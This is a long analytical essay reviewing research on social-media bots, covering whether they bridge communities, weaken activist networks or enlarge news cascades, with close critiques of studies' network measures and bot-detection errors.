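The bots also reached few of their targets, with only 192 of the 2,700 users following one. In a field report quoted by Lebkowsky (2012) in *Bots can shape social interaction*, the company acknowledged that each bot connected only a small part of its group, but still called the findings extremely significant.

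A bot that makes introductions is a *tertius iungens*, the third who joins, and it loses its position as a broker when the introductions succeed. If Max introduces Ali to Finn and they become contacts, Max's betweenness falls from 50 percent to about 15 percent, because most gardeners now have an equally short or shorter route to the cyclists through Ali and Finn. If the new tie lasts, it continues to affect who hears what long after Max is no longer needed. A measure of the bot's position at the end of the experiment would miss this lasting effect.

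Bots may be better at connecting users than at swaying political arguments. In a 2016 paper, Murthy and colleagues reported that bots they deployed on Twitter around political events in the United Kingdom gained little influence. The researchers argued that a bot's influence depends on the time, money and social connections behind it. That fits the infiltration results, in which bots gained access to a group mostly through its existing members.

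### Bots that join a conversation

The bots in these early tests mostly posed as people. CommentRobot, an AI-driven account that Weibo runs, is openly a bot and comments on users' posts. In *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov (2025) studied what happened to posts it commented on. The data covered 106,000 posts by 64,000 users in January 2024, according to *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), a summary by INFORMS, the journal's publisher. Posts with a comment from the bot received 23 percent more comments and 11 percent more likes.

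The study mainly compared people who had mentioned the bot in a post for the first time, many of them to ask for a comment. The bot could answer only about 40 percent of these posts, so the researchers could compare people who got a reply with those who did not. That is better than comparing them with everyone else on Weibo, but the replies were not random, because the bot was much more likely to answer a plain request for a comment than a question.

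One of the researchers' checks used chance differences in which posts the bot answered. A post is less likely to get a reply when many other people call on the bot at about the same minute, whatever the post says. This check also found a positive effect, but it implied that a comment from the bot multiplies likes roughly fifty-fold, which is hard to believe. A randomised online experiment with 348 Weibo users also supported the main finding, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

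Lysyakov notes in the INFORMS summary that people who joined in were often responding to other people rather than to the bot. So the bot brought people into contact in the comments, but it did not get the people who wrote the posts to post more overall. Gao and colleagues found that receiving a comment mainly led people to write more posts related to the bot.

CommentRobot appears under a post, where most of the people who meet are probably already in the author's circle, so it does not carry news from one community to another. In Gould and Fernandez's scheme, it is closest to an itinerant broker, an outsider who passes things between members of the same group. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that a bot can stimulate contact between people, but it provides little evidence on whether a bot can bridge a structural hole.

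A 2024 study of Reddit by Safadi, Lalor and Berente found that in communities with more bots that react automatically to posts, people connected with more of the other members but had fewer long exchanges with them. This resembles the trade-off between variety and volume in the recruiters' e-mail.

### Bots and lost ties in the Black Lives Matter protests

In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) ask whether bots can also loosen ties between people. They studied Twitter users who took part in the Black Lives Matter protests after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. They mapped who retweeted whom at the peak of the protests on 7 and 8 June, and compared this with maps of the same users' retweets in early May and early September. They kept only the core of the peak network, which consisted of 92,078 accounts, each linked to at least two others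 in the core.

Their first measure of cohesion is clustering, the proportion of pairs of a person's contacts that are linked to each other. In the gardening example, Hana has five contacts, who form ten pairs. Only Ali and Bea are linked, so her clustering is 0.1. If Ali and Bea stopped resharing each other, it would fall to zero, though Hana would still have five contacts. Li and colleagues calculated how clustering among human accounts changed between June and September in 3,291 of these personal networks.

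They measured bot exposure by counting the links between a person's contacts and bots at the peak. If Hana's two contacts, Ali and Bea, each had links to two bots, her exposure would be four. They left out her own links to bots because those partly reflect her choices.

People with greater exposure in June saw a larger fall in clustering, or a smaller rise, by September. With no controls, the coefficient on exposure is −0.28. Controlling for each network's initial clustering shrinks it to −0.03, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding controls for characteristics such as account age and activity gives a small coefficient of −0.04, which is just distinguishable from zero and about 86 percent smaller than the original.

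The second measure gives stronger results. Li and colleagues also identified 642 tightly knit communities at the peak and measured what proportion of the possible links between their human members existed. Communities with more links between bots and humans in June had lost more of their human links by September. Adding the controls changes the coefficient only from −0.87 to −0.71. But the whole model explains about 7 percent of the variation between communities, so most of that variation had other causes.

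These losses are relative. Across the whole human network, average clustering hardly changed (0.029 in June and 0.030 in September), and the density of human links rose. However, the two months are hard to compare because the June map includes only retweets about the protests, while the September map includes retweets on any topic. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with only protest-related retweets in September, greater exposure was still associated with greater loss on both measures.

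They also report that the loss was concentrated among supporters of the movement, but this finding is less certain. In the personal networks, greater exposure was associated with a fall in clustering among supporters and a rise among everyone else. The researchers split users at the median, so "everyone else" includes mild supporters as well as opponents. The difference between the two categories is not statistically significant in the communities, or in the personal networks when the September data include only protest-related retweets, though that check leaves only 714 networks.

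Even a strong association would not show that bots broke up these networks, because nobody assigned bots to some communities and kept them out of others. Bots that look for trending posts, for example, would be more likely to join a community that formed in a weekend around a viral video than one whose members had organised together for years. The first community would probably have fallen apart even without bots.

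The exposure measure is also a problem in the personal networks. It is a raw count, so people with many contacts at the peak will usually score higher, and the models do not adjust for how many they had then. Someone who gained 50 contacts during the protests would tend to have high exposure, and those contacts could easily have drifted apart three months later.

Li and colleagues suggest that bots add noise, which makes talking to other people less rewarding. Another possibility is that two activists who used to reshare each other both turn to the same bot for news. Their own tie lapses, and the bot becomes their only connection, filling a structural hole that it created. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not examine what the bots posted or test whether they ended up between the people who lost touch. The paper's statement that the erosion of ties has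 little to do with what bots say therefore goes beyond its evidence.

The bot labels are a bigger concern. Li and colleagues classified 55 percent of the accounts in the core as bots, while Ng and Carley estimated that about a fifth of Twitter users in general were bots. By Li and colleagues' count, 88 percent of the interactions at the peak involved at least one bot. They classified an account as a bot if the software gave it a bot probability of at least 0.65. Raising that threshold to 0.75 lowers the share of bots from 55 to 42 percent, so about 12,000 accounts, nearly a quarter of the supposed bots, count as bots only under the lower threshold.

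It seems more likely that many of the labelled accounts in the core of the protest network belonged to enthusiastic people than that bots were really this common there. Somebody who retweets protest news all day can look a lot like software. In September, 12 percent of the labelled bots were still retweeting about the movement, compared with 5 percent of the humans. This fits the first explanation, since committed activists would be expected to stay longest, but doesn't prove it, because a bot with a fixed trigger would also keep going.

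If many of the accounts labeled as bots belonged to activists, "bot exposure" would partly measure how many very active people a user's contacts were retweeting. The "human" network would also leave out many of the movement's most dedicated members and the ties between them.

Li and colleagues took some precautions against mislabelling accounts. They labelled an account a bot only if both a standard detection tool and their own classifier flagged it. They also got similar results on both measures with cut-offs from 0.65 to 0.75, so the results do not depend on the exact cut-off. But if the software tends to mistake very active people for bots, it will probably do so at all of these cut-offs.

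*Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, used a stronger comparison. It matched Twitter users who interacted directly with bots around the Extinction Rebellion climate protests of November and December 2019 with similar users who did not. Those who interacted with bots became more negative afterwards, but not less engaged. This comes closer to showing that bots affect people, but matching controls only for differences that researchers can measure, and users who get into exchanges with bots during a heated protest may already have been growing more negative.

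## Do bots hold bridging positions on real platforms?

Researchers usually look for bots between communities in a retweet network, which links two accounts when one has reshared the other's posts. They label some accounts as bots and then check their positions in the network. Some studies have found bots in very prominent positions, and others at the margins.

Schuchard, Crooks and colleagues (2019), in *Bots in Nets*, studied 30.4 million tweets from 2016 about the American presidential primaries, the conflict in Ukraine and censorship in Turkey. They labelled only 0.28 percent of the users as bots, but these accounts held a large share of the top places on three measures of centrality, including betweenness. Weng and Lin (2022), in *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, ranked accounts by betweenness in a sample of tweets about the pandemic. They could score 29 of the top 30 accounts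 for automation, and 19 of those looked like bots.

In *Building Bridges between Users and Content across Multiple Platforms during Natural Disasters*, Ng, Farr and Cruickshank (2025) studied posts about two hurricanes and labelled 67.2 percent of bridging users as bots, compared with 0.5 percent of other users. In *Rise of the Machines?*, Hagen, Neely and colleagues (2020) examined Twitter discussion of Robert Mueller's Special Counsel investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. They concluded that bots weakened the influence of media personalities and experts, and made it look as if a community had formed around far-right messages.

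Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco (2022), in *Brexit and bots*, found that bots in the Brexit debate of late 2019 mostly stayed at the edge of a single community, and that genuine users rarely retweeted them. González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, studied two protest movements. Accounts Twitter had verified as authentic and of public interest were much more visible than bots, though bots got slightly more attention than ordinary people.

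| Study | Event | What a link means | How accounts came to be labelled bots | Measure of position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuchard and colleagues | US primaries, Ukraine conflict and Turkish censorship, 2016 | One account retweeted the other | DeBot, which looks for synchronised activity | Number of links, eigenvector centrality, betweenness | 0.28% of users, but as much as half of one top-ten list |
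| Hagen and colleagues | Mueller investigation | Both took part in a Twitter discussion network | Bot-like behaviour | Network structure and influence | Traditional voices lost influence; a far-right community seemed to form |
| Weng and Lin | Covid-19 tweets, May 2021 | One account retweeted the other | Botometer score above 0.5 | Betweenness | 19 of the 29 top accounts scored as bots |
| Ng and colleagues | Hurricanes Helene and Milton, 2024 | The two accounts posted similar text | BotBuster, using only the username | Whether removing the account splits the network | 67.2% of bridging users and 0.5% of others were labelled bots |
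| Bruno and colleagues | Brexit debate, 2019 | One account retweeted the other | The top 7% of Botometer scores, leaving out verified accounts | Participation score and importance within the community | Bots scored low on both |
| González-Bailón and De Domenico | Catalan referendum, 2017, and Yellow Vests, 2018 | One account retweeted the other | The researchers' own classifier, leaving out verified accounts | Retweets received | Verified accounts far ahead, bots slightly ahead of other users |

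The studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest, because they measured different things. Only Bruno and colleagues measured how each account's links were spread across communities. González-Bailón and De Domenico measured popularity, which a hub like Hana can have without any links outside gardening. Hagen and colleagues' finding concerns a community around one side's messages, so it is more relevant to influence than to whether bots connected separate groups.

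### Retweet data hide the go-between

Suppose Ali posts a photo on Twitter, Max retweets it, and Finn sees it on Max's page and retweets it too. Twitter's data record both as retweets of Ali. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* that every cascade is therefore shaped like a star, with all the retweeters attached directly to the original author.

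On a map made from this one photo, Max is linked only to Ali. His betweenness and participation score are both zero, although the photo reached the cyclists only because of him. Ali, who has never had any contact with Finn, appears to connect the two communities.

Retweet data can also make an account look like a broker when it isn't one. Suppose a bot with no followers reshares one of Ali's posts and one of Finn's. If researchers ignore the direction of retweets, as Bruno and colleagues did, the bot has one link to each community and a participation score of 0.5, the same as Max's in the original example, even though nobody has received anything from it.

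Keeping the direction of the links, as Weng and Lin did, doesn't solve the problem. To lie on a path between two others, an account must then have retweeted someone and been retweeted, but the two retweets can involve unrelated posts. Max might reshare Ali's photo, then write a post about brakes that Finn reshares. The map would then contain a path from Ali through Max to Finn, even though no post had travelled from Ali to Finn through Max.

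Betweenness in a retweet network partly measures how much an account reshares and how popular its own posts are. This may be why Donald Trump's account had the highest betweenness in Schuchard and colleagues' election data.

Another problem is that Weng and Lin built their network from a random 1 percent of the tweets. It has 100,113 accounts but only 86,453 links, so it must have at least 13,660 separate pieces. More than 99 percent of the accounts had a betweenness of zero. The top account lay on only about 440 shortest paths, although the network has about ten billion ordered pairs of accounts.

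A path of two retweets has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in full in a 1 percent sample. The top-ranked accounts are therefore likely to be those that retweeted and were retweeted so often that a few of their paths were sampled. Several of the top 30 have names that refer to India's Congress party, so some of these "bridges" may have connected supporters of the same party. For both reasons, the ranking is very weak evidence that bots connected separate communities.

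Researchers can partly repair the data if they know who follows whom. The UK election cascades that Di Marco and colleagues used were built on the assumption that each person retweeted from the most recent resharer they follow. If Finn follows Max but not Ali, this correctly attaches Finn to Max. But the assumption fails when people find posts through search or recommendations. In *Bots among Us* (2019), Münch, Puschmann and colleagues instead looked for bots in the German Twitter follow network, which shows lasting ties but not whether anything passes along them.

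### Why busy accounts rank highly

A bot that reshares constantly will rise in some rankings whatever its effect on other people. One such ranking is by out-degree, the number of accounts that an account has retweeted. Another measure, eigenvector centrality, is high for accounts linked to other well-connected accounts. If the calculation ignores the direction of links, a bot can raise this score by retweeting celebrities, even if they never retweet it.

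Schuchard and colleagues' strongest results are for eigenvector centrality. Bots took 43 of the top 100 places in the American data and five of the top ten in the Ukrainian data. The top two accounts in the Ukrainian ranking were bots with few links, which the researchers think had connected themselves to popular accounts while staying inconspicuous.

The counts in the paper work out to an average of 211 retweets per bot in the American data in February 2016, compared with 3.7 for everyone else. The way the detector, DeBot, works partly explains this gap. *Insights into elections* (Schuchard and Crooks, 2021) reports that DeBot flags accounts with more than 40 synchronised events within a window of time. An account that tweets three times a month can't qualify, so the bots DeBot finds are bound to be much busier than the average user.

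Comparing bots with people who retweet just as much would be more informative. If those people rank equally high, then the bots' prominence comes from their activity rather than from any special position in the network.

In Schuchard and Crooks's data on the 2018 midterm elections, bots seem to stand out for their own activity. Accounts that DeBot, one of the study's three bot detectors, labelled as bots made up 0.75 percent of the retweet network but more than 20 percent of the top 100 accounts by out-degree, a measure of how much an account retweets others. Few bots found by any of the three detectors ranked highly for being retweeted.

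The 2019 study also found bots in all of the largest communities, but they were unevenly distributed. One community in the Ukrainian data had 6 percent of the users and 29 percent of the bots. Bots as a group were therefore widespread, but individual bots may not have connected communities. For example, a gardening bot and a cycling bot can each be present in its own community without linking the two.

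### The hurricane study

Ng and colleagues searched X, YouTube and Reddit for posts about Helene and Milton, two hurricanes that hit the United States in 2024. They linked two users if they had posted similar text, and kept only clusters of more than ten users. That left 789 users connected by 35,889 links. They counted a user as bridging if removing that user would break the network into more pieces.

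A link in this network means that two users posted similar text, whether or not either had seen the other's posts. Two strangers who copied the same storm warning would be linked, even if one was on Reddit and the other on YouTube. To be a bridge, a user had to post text resembling that of two otherwise separate clusters. A news outlet could easily do this by covering both hurricanes, and news broadcasters were among the most common types of user in the network. Many of them may well have used software to post. But such an outlet connects two topics, and the people who write about them may have no contact with the outlet or with each other.

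The removal test also picks out some accounts that aren't brokers in the sense used so far. In the gardening example, Hana is linked only to gardeners, but she counts as a bridge because removing her cuts off Carl, Dina and Emil, who have no other links. Max counts too, but if Nora has the same four links, neither Max nor Nora counts.

The size of the bridging group is also unclear. According to the paper, fewer than 1 percent of nodes are bridges. If that meant 1 percent of the 789 users, at most seven would be bridges, and no share of a group that small rounds to 67.2 percent. The smallest group that gives this figure is 58 users, of whom 39 would be bots.

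The "fewer than 1 percent" probably refers to all of the roughly 8,400 users collected, since 58 users would be 0.7 percent of that group but 7 percent of the pruned network. The paper's other percentages fit this reading. The 34.5 percent of bridging users with an identifiable social identity is 20 out of 58, and the 0.5 percent of other users labelled as bots would be four out of 731.

If those are the right numbers, the difference between 39 of 58 and four of 731 is far too large to be due to chance. But it may show only that bridging users have unusual usernames. Although BotBuster can use several kinds of information about an account, Ng and colleagues gave it only the username, because that was what the three platforms had in common. They also found that bridging users tended to have longer usernames with more words in capitals, and BotBuster may have been responding to those features.

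The implied share of bots among the 789 users is also only about 5 percent, far below the fifth that Ng and Carley estimated for Twitter users in general. The two figures come from different populations and methods, but the gap is another reason to doubt the labels. Checking the 58 accounts by hand could settle much of this. Until someone does, the 67.2 percent figure is not a usable estimate of the share of brokers that are bots.

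### Bots at the edge of the Brexit debate

Bruno and colleagues collected more than ten million English-language tweets containing the word "Brexit" from 20 November to 23 December 2019, a period that included a general election. They labelled the 7 percent of users with the highest bot scores as bots, so they chose the overall share of bots and did not measure it. Most of these bots had low participation scores and were unimportant within their own communities.

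Low participation scores are partly a matter of arithmetic. An account with one link must score 1 − (1/1)² = 0, whatever its habits. Suppose there are two communities of equal size and every account tosses a coin to decide which one to retweet from. With k links, the average score is then

P = ½ × (1 − 1/k)

That gives 0 for an account with one link, 0.25 with two and 0.45 with ten. None of these accounts favors its own community, but those with fewer links appear to favor it more. Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that this affects their results, because the bots very often made only one or a few retweets. Comparing bots with humans who had the same number of links would help.

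The Brexit result and that of Schuchard and colleagues both depend heavily on how active the labelled accounts were, which helps explain the contrast between them. DeBot selected very busy accounts, which ranked near the centre, while the method used on the Brexit data selected many quiet ones, which were at the edge.

Still, the Brexit result holds as a description. An account that retweeted only one person about Brexit can't have linked two communities by retweeting in that debate, even if it wasn't designed to stay within one. But it may have been active elsewhere. Many of the hashtags that bots promoted concerned Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, so some bots could have been carrying material between British and American politics, which a network built from tweets that mention Brexit would mostly not show.

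The retweet figures are harder to interpret. Bots made 5.6 percent of the retweets and quotes in the data, but only 0.7 percent of the retweets by genuine unverified users were of bots' posts. More than 92 percent of the bots' retweets were of genuine accounts, verified or not. Attention therefore seems to have gone almost entirely from bots to genuine accounts.

But the 0.7 percent counts only posts that bots wrote themselves. If a bot reshared a politician's tweet and a thousand people found it that way and reshared it, Twitter credited all of those retweets to the politician. Although the figure is good evidence that people rarely spread the bots' own words, it is poor evidence about whether bots acted as brokers, because they mainly reshared other people's posts.

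Bots in the pro-Trump community received an average of 14.6 retweets each over the whole period, compared with 3.5 in the anti-Brexit community. But genuine unverified users in the pro-Trump community averaged 34.

González-Bailón and De Domenico also measured centrality by retweets received, so their results have the same limitation. Their data covered about 630,000 Twitter users around the 2017 Catalan independence referendum and 880,000 during France's Yellow Vest protests in 2018. They shuffled the labels between accounts to see what chance would produce. Verified accounts received far more retweets than in the shuffled data, even after the researchers controlled for followers and activity.

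The comparison is unusual, however, because the verified group consisted only of accounts whose behaviour looked automated, such as those of news organisations, journalists and public figures. The classifier treated these much like the unverified bots, and Twitter's verification badge separated the two groups. If the researchers had counted every automated-looking account as a bot, as they might have under a definition that ignores purpose, the most central accounts in both protests would have been bots. So the study shows that authenticity and public standing mattered for visibility, but it provides less evidence about the effect of automation.

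They also tested whether bots changed which news outlets people saw. Some outlets were much more prominent on Twitter than their web audience would suggest. More bots retweeted these outlets, but so did more people, and the *proportion* of bots among their resharers was unrelated to the gain in prominence. This is evidence against the idea that bots made obscure outlets prominent, at least in these two protests.

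### How detector errors change the results

All six studies rely on a person or a program to judge which accounts are bots. Suppose 500 out of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 95 percent of the bots but wrongly flags 5 percent of the human accounts. It flags 475 bots and 475 humans, so half of the accounts the study treats as bots are human.

That would be a good detector. Weng and Lin cite a test score of 0.99 for Botometer, which means that it scores a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen person 99 percent of the time. The error rates in the example are compatible with such a score. But there are 19 people for every bot, so a small error rate among people produces as many false bots as there are real ones.

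Random errors in bot detection make real differences between bots and people look smaller. If 10 percent of bots and 1 percent of people were brokers, and half the flagged accounts were actually people, about 5.5 percent of flagged accounts would be brokers, compared with 1 percent of the rest. The tenfold difference would look about half as large.

Errors that aren't random can create a difference out of nothing. Suppose instead that the network has 200 brokers and all of them are people. They post at all hours to several communities, so the detector flags 30 percent of them instead of 5 percent. The results would then be:

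| | Accounts | Real bots | Flagged as bots | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers | 200 | 0 | 60 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 500 | 940 | 9.6% |

A researcher would report that brokers were three times as likely as other accounts to be bots, even though no broker in the network is a bot. A more accurate detector would help only if it was also more accurate for very active people. Li and colleagues may have mislabelled activists as bots in the Black Lives Matter data, which would cause the same kind of error.

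Detectors can also miss bots. Schuchard and colleagues cite estimates that 9 to 15 percent of Twitter accounts were bots, while DeBot flagged 0.28 percent of the accounts in their data. If 9 percent of those accounts were bots, DeBot caught at most about 3 percent of them, and nearly all the rest were in the "human" group.

Schuchard and Crooks ran three detectors on the same 3.2 million accounts from the 2018 midterm elections. At least one detector flagged 254,492 accounts, but all three agreed on only eight. If each detector had flagged as many accounts as it did, but at random, all three would have agreed on about 32.

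Agreement between pairs of detectors varied. Botometer and Bot-hunter, a detector from Carnegie Mellon University, flagged about 16,600 of the same accounts, more than three times as many as expected by chance. DeBot and Botometer had only about 400 in common, about half as many as expected by chance.

This comparison probably exaggerates how much the detectors disagree. The researchers used a strict cut-off of 0.8 for the two detectors that give scores, DeBot had evaluated only a limited sample of Twitter accounts, and Botometer can't score suspended accounts. The detectors may also be designed to find different kinds of bots. But no bot in the top 50 on any of the four centrality measures was flagged by more than one detector, so the choice of detector could determine which accounts a study presents as central bots.

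Language is another source of error. *The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter*, a study of the 2021 Iranian presidential election, found that the most retweeted 1 percent of accounts in two opposing communities had average bot scores of 0.81 and 0.78, far above the 0.43 at which Bruno and colleagues called an account a bot. If these scores are accurate, the most visible accounts were likely bots, which contradicts González-Bailón and De Domenico. But Weng and Lin note that Botometer's scores are imprecise, especially across languages, and popular accounts often look automated.

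How a study treats verified accounts may matter as much as its bot-detection software. *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events* (Stella, Cristoforetti and De Domenico, 2019) labelled 13.4 percent of users as bots and reported that humans interacted with bots in 43 percent of retweets. The most comparable figure in the Brexit data is under 1 percent. The two studies covered different votes and calculated their percentages differently, but a gap this large suggests that they also defined "bot" differently. Bruno and colleagues never labelled a verified account as a bot, and counting even a few heavily retweeted newsrooms as bots could greatly change the total.

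### Which results survive

Some narrow findings are solid. The synchronised accounts that DeBot detects reshare other people's posts very widely. Most of the accounts labelled as bots in the Brexit debate did little to link communities within it. During the two protests, posts by verified accounts got far more retweets than those by unverified bots. These findings are compatible, since an account can reshare a great deal without anyone resharing what it writes.

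The claim that bots are especially likely to be brokers has much weaker support. It rests mainly on measures that give active accounts higher scores, and on bot labels that may also be applied more often to active accounts. The claim that bots are seldom brokers is not well established either, because the usual data don't show when an account succeeds as a go-between. The Brexit study comes closest to testing the position directly, and on that basis it's reasonable to think that most ordinary bots are not brokers. A few bots could still be effective brokers without affecting the averages.

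Finding bots in bridging positions would require reliable bot labels, a comparison with equally active people, and a record of which reshare each user saw. Platforms have that record, but none of the studies above had access to it.

### Newer studies and confirmed accounts

Newer research has moved from bots towards coordinated accounts, automated or not. This avoids some of the problems with bot detectors, though inferring coordination from similar behaviour can wrongly flag genuine enthusiasts.

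*Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) classified accounts as coordinated if they habitually retweeted the same posts. It classified 96.4 percent of these accounts as contrarian on science, compared with about 29 percent of other accounts. This suggests that the coordinated accounts worked within one camp and were poorly placed to connect contrarians with everyone else. They could still connect different kinds of contrarians, such as people who reject vaccines and people who reject climate science.

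*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) found that coordinated accounts and other accounts occupied different positions within cascades. Links between the two types levelled off at about 50 percent of all links in a cascade, however many coordinated accounts took part. This ceiling isn't evidence that coordinated accounts seek out bridging positions, because random mixing has the same ceiling. If a share p of the accounts is coordinated and links form at random, a share 2p(1 − p) of the links will join the two types, and this is never more than half.

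The most reliable labels come from platforms. Di Marco and colleagues used 19 retweet networks built around state-backed campaigns whose accounts a platform had identified. They simulated a message that started from all of a campaign's accounts at once and spread along each link with the same probability. They then repeated this with the same number of accounts chosen at random, and again with accounts from the most densely connected core of the network.

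The results varied widely between campaigns. In several, the campaign's accounts reached at least as many users as accounts in the core. This is better evidence that inauthentic accounts can hold good positions than a high bot score would be, because it doesn't depend on a bot detector.

However, an account can be well placed to start a message without being a bridge between communities. The networks also keep the star-shaped records, so an account does well in the simulation if many users retweeted its own posts. The data combine the campaigns' accounts with other users who posted the same hashtags, which may also affect the results, since a campaign can be expected to look central in a network that consists largely of its own accounts. In the Spanish network, 140 of the 275 accounts belonged to the campaign, while one Russian campaign had only seven accounts in a network of 10,141.

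Di Marco and colleagues got a different result for 49,331 cascades from the 2019 UK election, which they reconstructed using follower data. For each cascade, they counted the ordinary users who had apparently reshared directly from a coordinated account. They divided this count by the most users that the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached from the best positions in that cascade. By this measure, coordinated accounts had little influence. But researchers had inferred the coordination from similar behaviour, so these accounts may have been sincere party supporters rather than fake ones.

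To check whether the difference came from the method, Di Marco and colleagues also reconstructed cascades from the campaign networks and applied the first method to them. The campaigns' influence was again comparable to that in the simulations. The difference between the British accounts and the state-backed ones therefore seems to come from the accounts or the data rather than the method.

Similar analyses of AI-driven accounts have so far mainly covered networks where these accounts interact with each other. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) mapped agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by the topic communities they took part in. Only four agents ranked in the top ten for both number of links and betweenness. Because Moltbook has no human communities to connect, its data can't show whether such agents would become brokers between people.

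## Does bot activity make cascades larger?

Bots make a cascade larger because their own reshares count towards its size. Whether they also bring in more people depends on how far the same post would have travelled without them, which nobody can observe once bots have shared it. Recent evidence suggests that crude amplification brings in few extra people, and that several accounts are more effective than one account that repeats itself.

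Suppose a post gets 1,000 reshares, 300 from bots and 700 from people. Two hundred of the people found it through a bot, but 150 of those would have found it somewhere else and reshared it anyway. Without the bots, 650 people would have reshared the post, so the bots added 50 people, or about 8 percent.

Even a perfect record of who reshared from whom would not show whether people would have reshared a post without the bots. If 300 bots and 700 people each reshare a post once, and 200 of those people found it through the bots, deleting the bots and those 200 people leaves 500 reshares. A researcher might then conclude that the bots had doubled the size of the cascade. Deleting only the bots leaves all 700 people, which might lead a researcher to conclude that the bots had no effect on them. The record can also hide an effect, because if bot reshares lead a feed to show the post more widely,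 the people who see it there will seem to have no connection to the bots.

### Unreliable news in 2016

The best-known evidence that bots help misinformation spread comes from Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*. They collected 13.6 million tweets posted between May 2016 and March 2017 that linked to articles from 120 websites with a reputation for publishing false or misleading stories. In a random sample of the accounts that posted these links, 6 percent looked like bots, but those accounts produced 31 percent of the tweets. The researchers also checked whether their bot detector, Botometer, simply gave high scores to busy accounts, and found no sign that it did.

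Likely bots did two things that could help an article spread. Among accounts that shared the 1,000 most viral articles, likely bots were most common in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter. The accounts with the highest bot scores also tended to mention people with more followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, all linking to the same false claim about millions of illegal votes. If someone that prominent reshares a link, the bot reaches a huge audience even without a good position in the network.

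Shao and colleagues conjecture that early sharing by bots makes an article more likely to go viral, but they looked for early bot sharing only in articles that did go viral. Bots may have been just as common in the first seconds of sharing for articles that did not. Software that posts every new article from a website will always be among the first to share each one, whether or not it goes viral. The evidence on mentions has a similar gap, because it covers how many followers the mentioned people had but not whether they responded.

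People retweeted links from likely bots almost as often as links from other people. In the 2019 Brexit debate, by contrast, people rarely retweeted bots' own posts. Part of the reason may be that bots supplied so many of the links to these websites.

Articles with more tweets from bots also had disproportionately more tweets from people, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign that bots amplify human sharing. They did not see this pattern for articles by fact-checkers. However, the pattern could appear even if bots have no effect, because a popular article attracts both bots and people, and the supply of bots may run out first. If 50 bots promote a website and all of them have shared an article, only people can make it more popular, so human tweets will grow faster than bot tweets.

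The researchers then deleted accounts from a retweet network to see how many articles and retweets would disappear. Deleting the most retweeted accounts had the largest effect, and few of those accounts were likely to be bots. Deleting the accounts with the highest bot scores was the next best way to reduce the number of articles in circulation. It also reduced retweets well once about 10 percent of the accounts, or some 23,000, had been deleted.

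This exercise doesn't estimate the counterfactual either. Twitter credits every retweet to the original author, so deleting a bot that only passed links on removes only its own retweets and misses any effect it had as a broker. Deleting a bot that posted links itself removes every retweet it received, although some of the people who retweeted it would have found the same article elsewhere.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The spread of true and false news online*, also from 2018, is often cited for the opposing view. They studied about 126,000 cascades of fact-checked stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. False stories spread further than true ones, even after they removed suspected bots.

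That result is about the gap between true and false news, and it leaves open how much bots add to both. Suppose false stories reach 2,000 people on average and true stories 1,000, and that without bots the figures would be 1,000 and 500. Bots would have doubled the reach of both, but false stories would reach twice as many people as true ones with or without them. Vosoughi and colleagues found that bots accelerated true and false stories at about the same rate. Their study is therefore good evidence that people's choices explain why false news spreads more, but it doesn't show that bots are harmless. Shao and colleagues also object that it did not consider bots that reshare links first posted by people, as a broker would.

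Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018) studied nearly 4 million tweets about the 2017 Catalan independence referendum. They found that bots at the edge of the network addressed influential people in both camps, and exposed supporters of independence to violent content. This is further evidence that bots can contact central people from the edge of a network, but it provides less evidence about what those people then passed on.

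### Several bots or one bot that repeats itself

An experiment with invented hashtags gives a much clearer idea of what would have happened without bots, because a hashtag nobody has used before would almost certainly not have spread by itself. In *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), students in Denmark built 39 Twitter bots that posed as people and gained about 25,000 followers. Many users followed more than one bot. The bots then worked together to promote eight new hashtags, including #getyourflushot and one for a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco.

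Mønsted and colleagues tested whether simple or complex contagion better explained who retweeted. In their model of simple contagion, if the bots that a user follows post the hashtag N times, the probability that the user retweets it is

P = 1 − (1 − ρq)^N

Here q is the chance that the user notices a given tweet, and ρ is the chance that they retweet it once they notice it. In the complex contagion model, the probability depends on how many different bots the user has noticed, and rises most steeply around a threshold.

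If q, the chance of noticing each tweet, is 0.2, a user who follows one bot that tweets the hashtag ten times has an 89 percent chance of noticing it, but from at most one source. If the user follows ten bots that tweet it once each, the chance of noticing it is the same, and the user has a 62 percent chance of noticing it from at least two bots.

Complex contagion fitted the data better for every value of q the researchers tried, though the difference was small when q was below 0.1. They tried a range of values because they didn't know which tweets people had seen. Under complex contagion, an operator with ten posts would do better to spread them over several accounts. The threshold in this model is gradual, so a lone broker can still have some effect.

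A weakness of the experiment is that it did not randomly assign users to follow one bot or several. The bots looked for people who would follow them back, including some who advertised this in their profiles. Someone who follows five strangers back may also retweet almost anything. Mønsted and colleagues note that other bots tend to follow back too, so some of the followers may have been automated. The bots also retweeted each other, which makes it harder to distinguish one source from several. Randomly assigning users to see the same hashtag from either one bot or three would have given a much clearer answer.

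### Posting a lot and reaching people

A bot's share of posts poorly predicts its share of attention. In *Stance and influence of Twitter users regarding the Brexit referendum*, Grčar, Cherepnalkoski and colleagues (2017) analysed 4.5 million tweets from the weeks before the 2016 vote and found that the most productive users were not the most influential. They measured influence with the h-index, which is normally used for scientists. A user's score is the largest number h for which h of their tweets each received at least h retweets. Someone with 20 tweets that were each retweeted 20 times therefore scores higher (20) than someone with 5,000 tweets that were each retweeted once (1).

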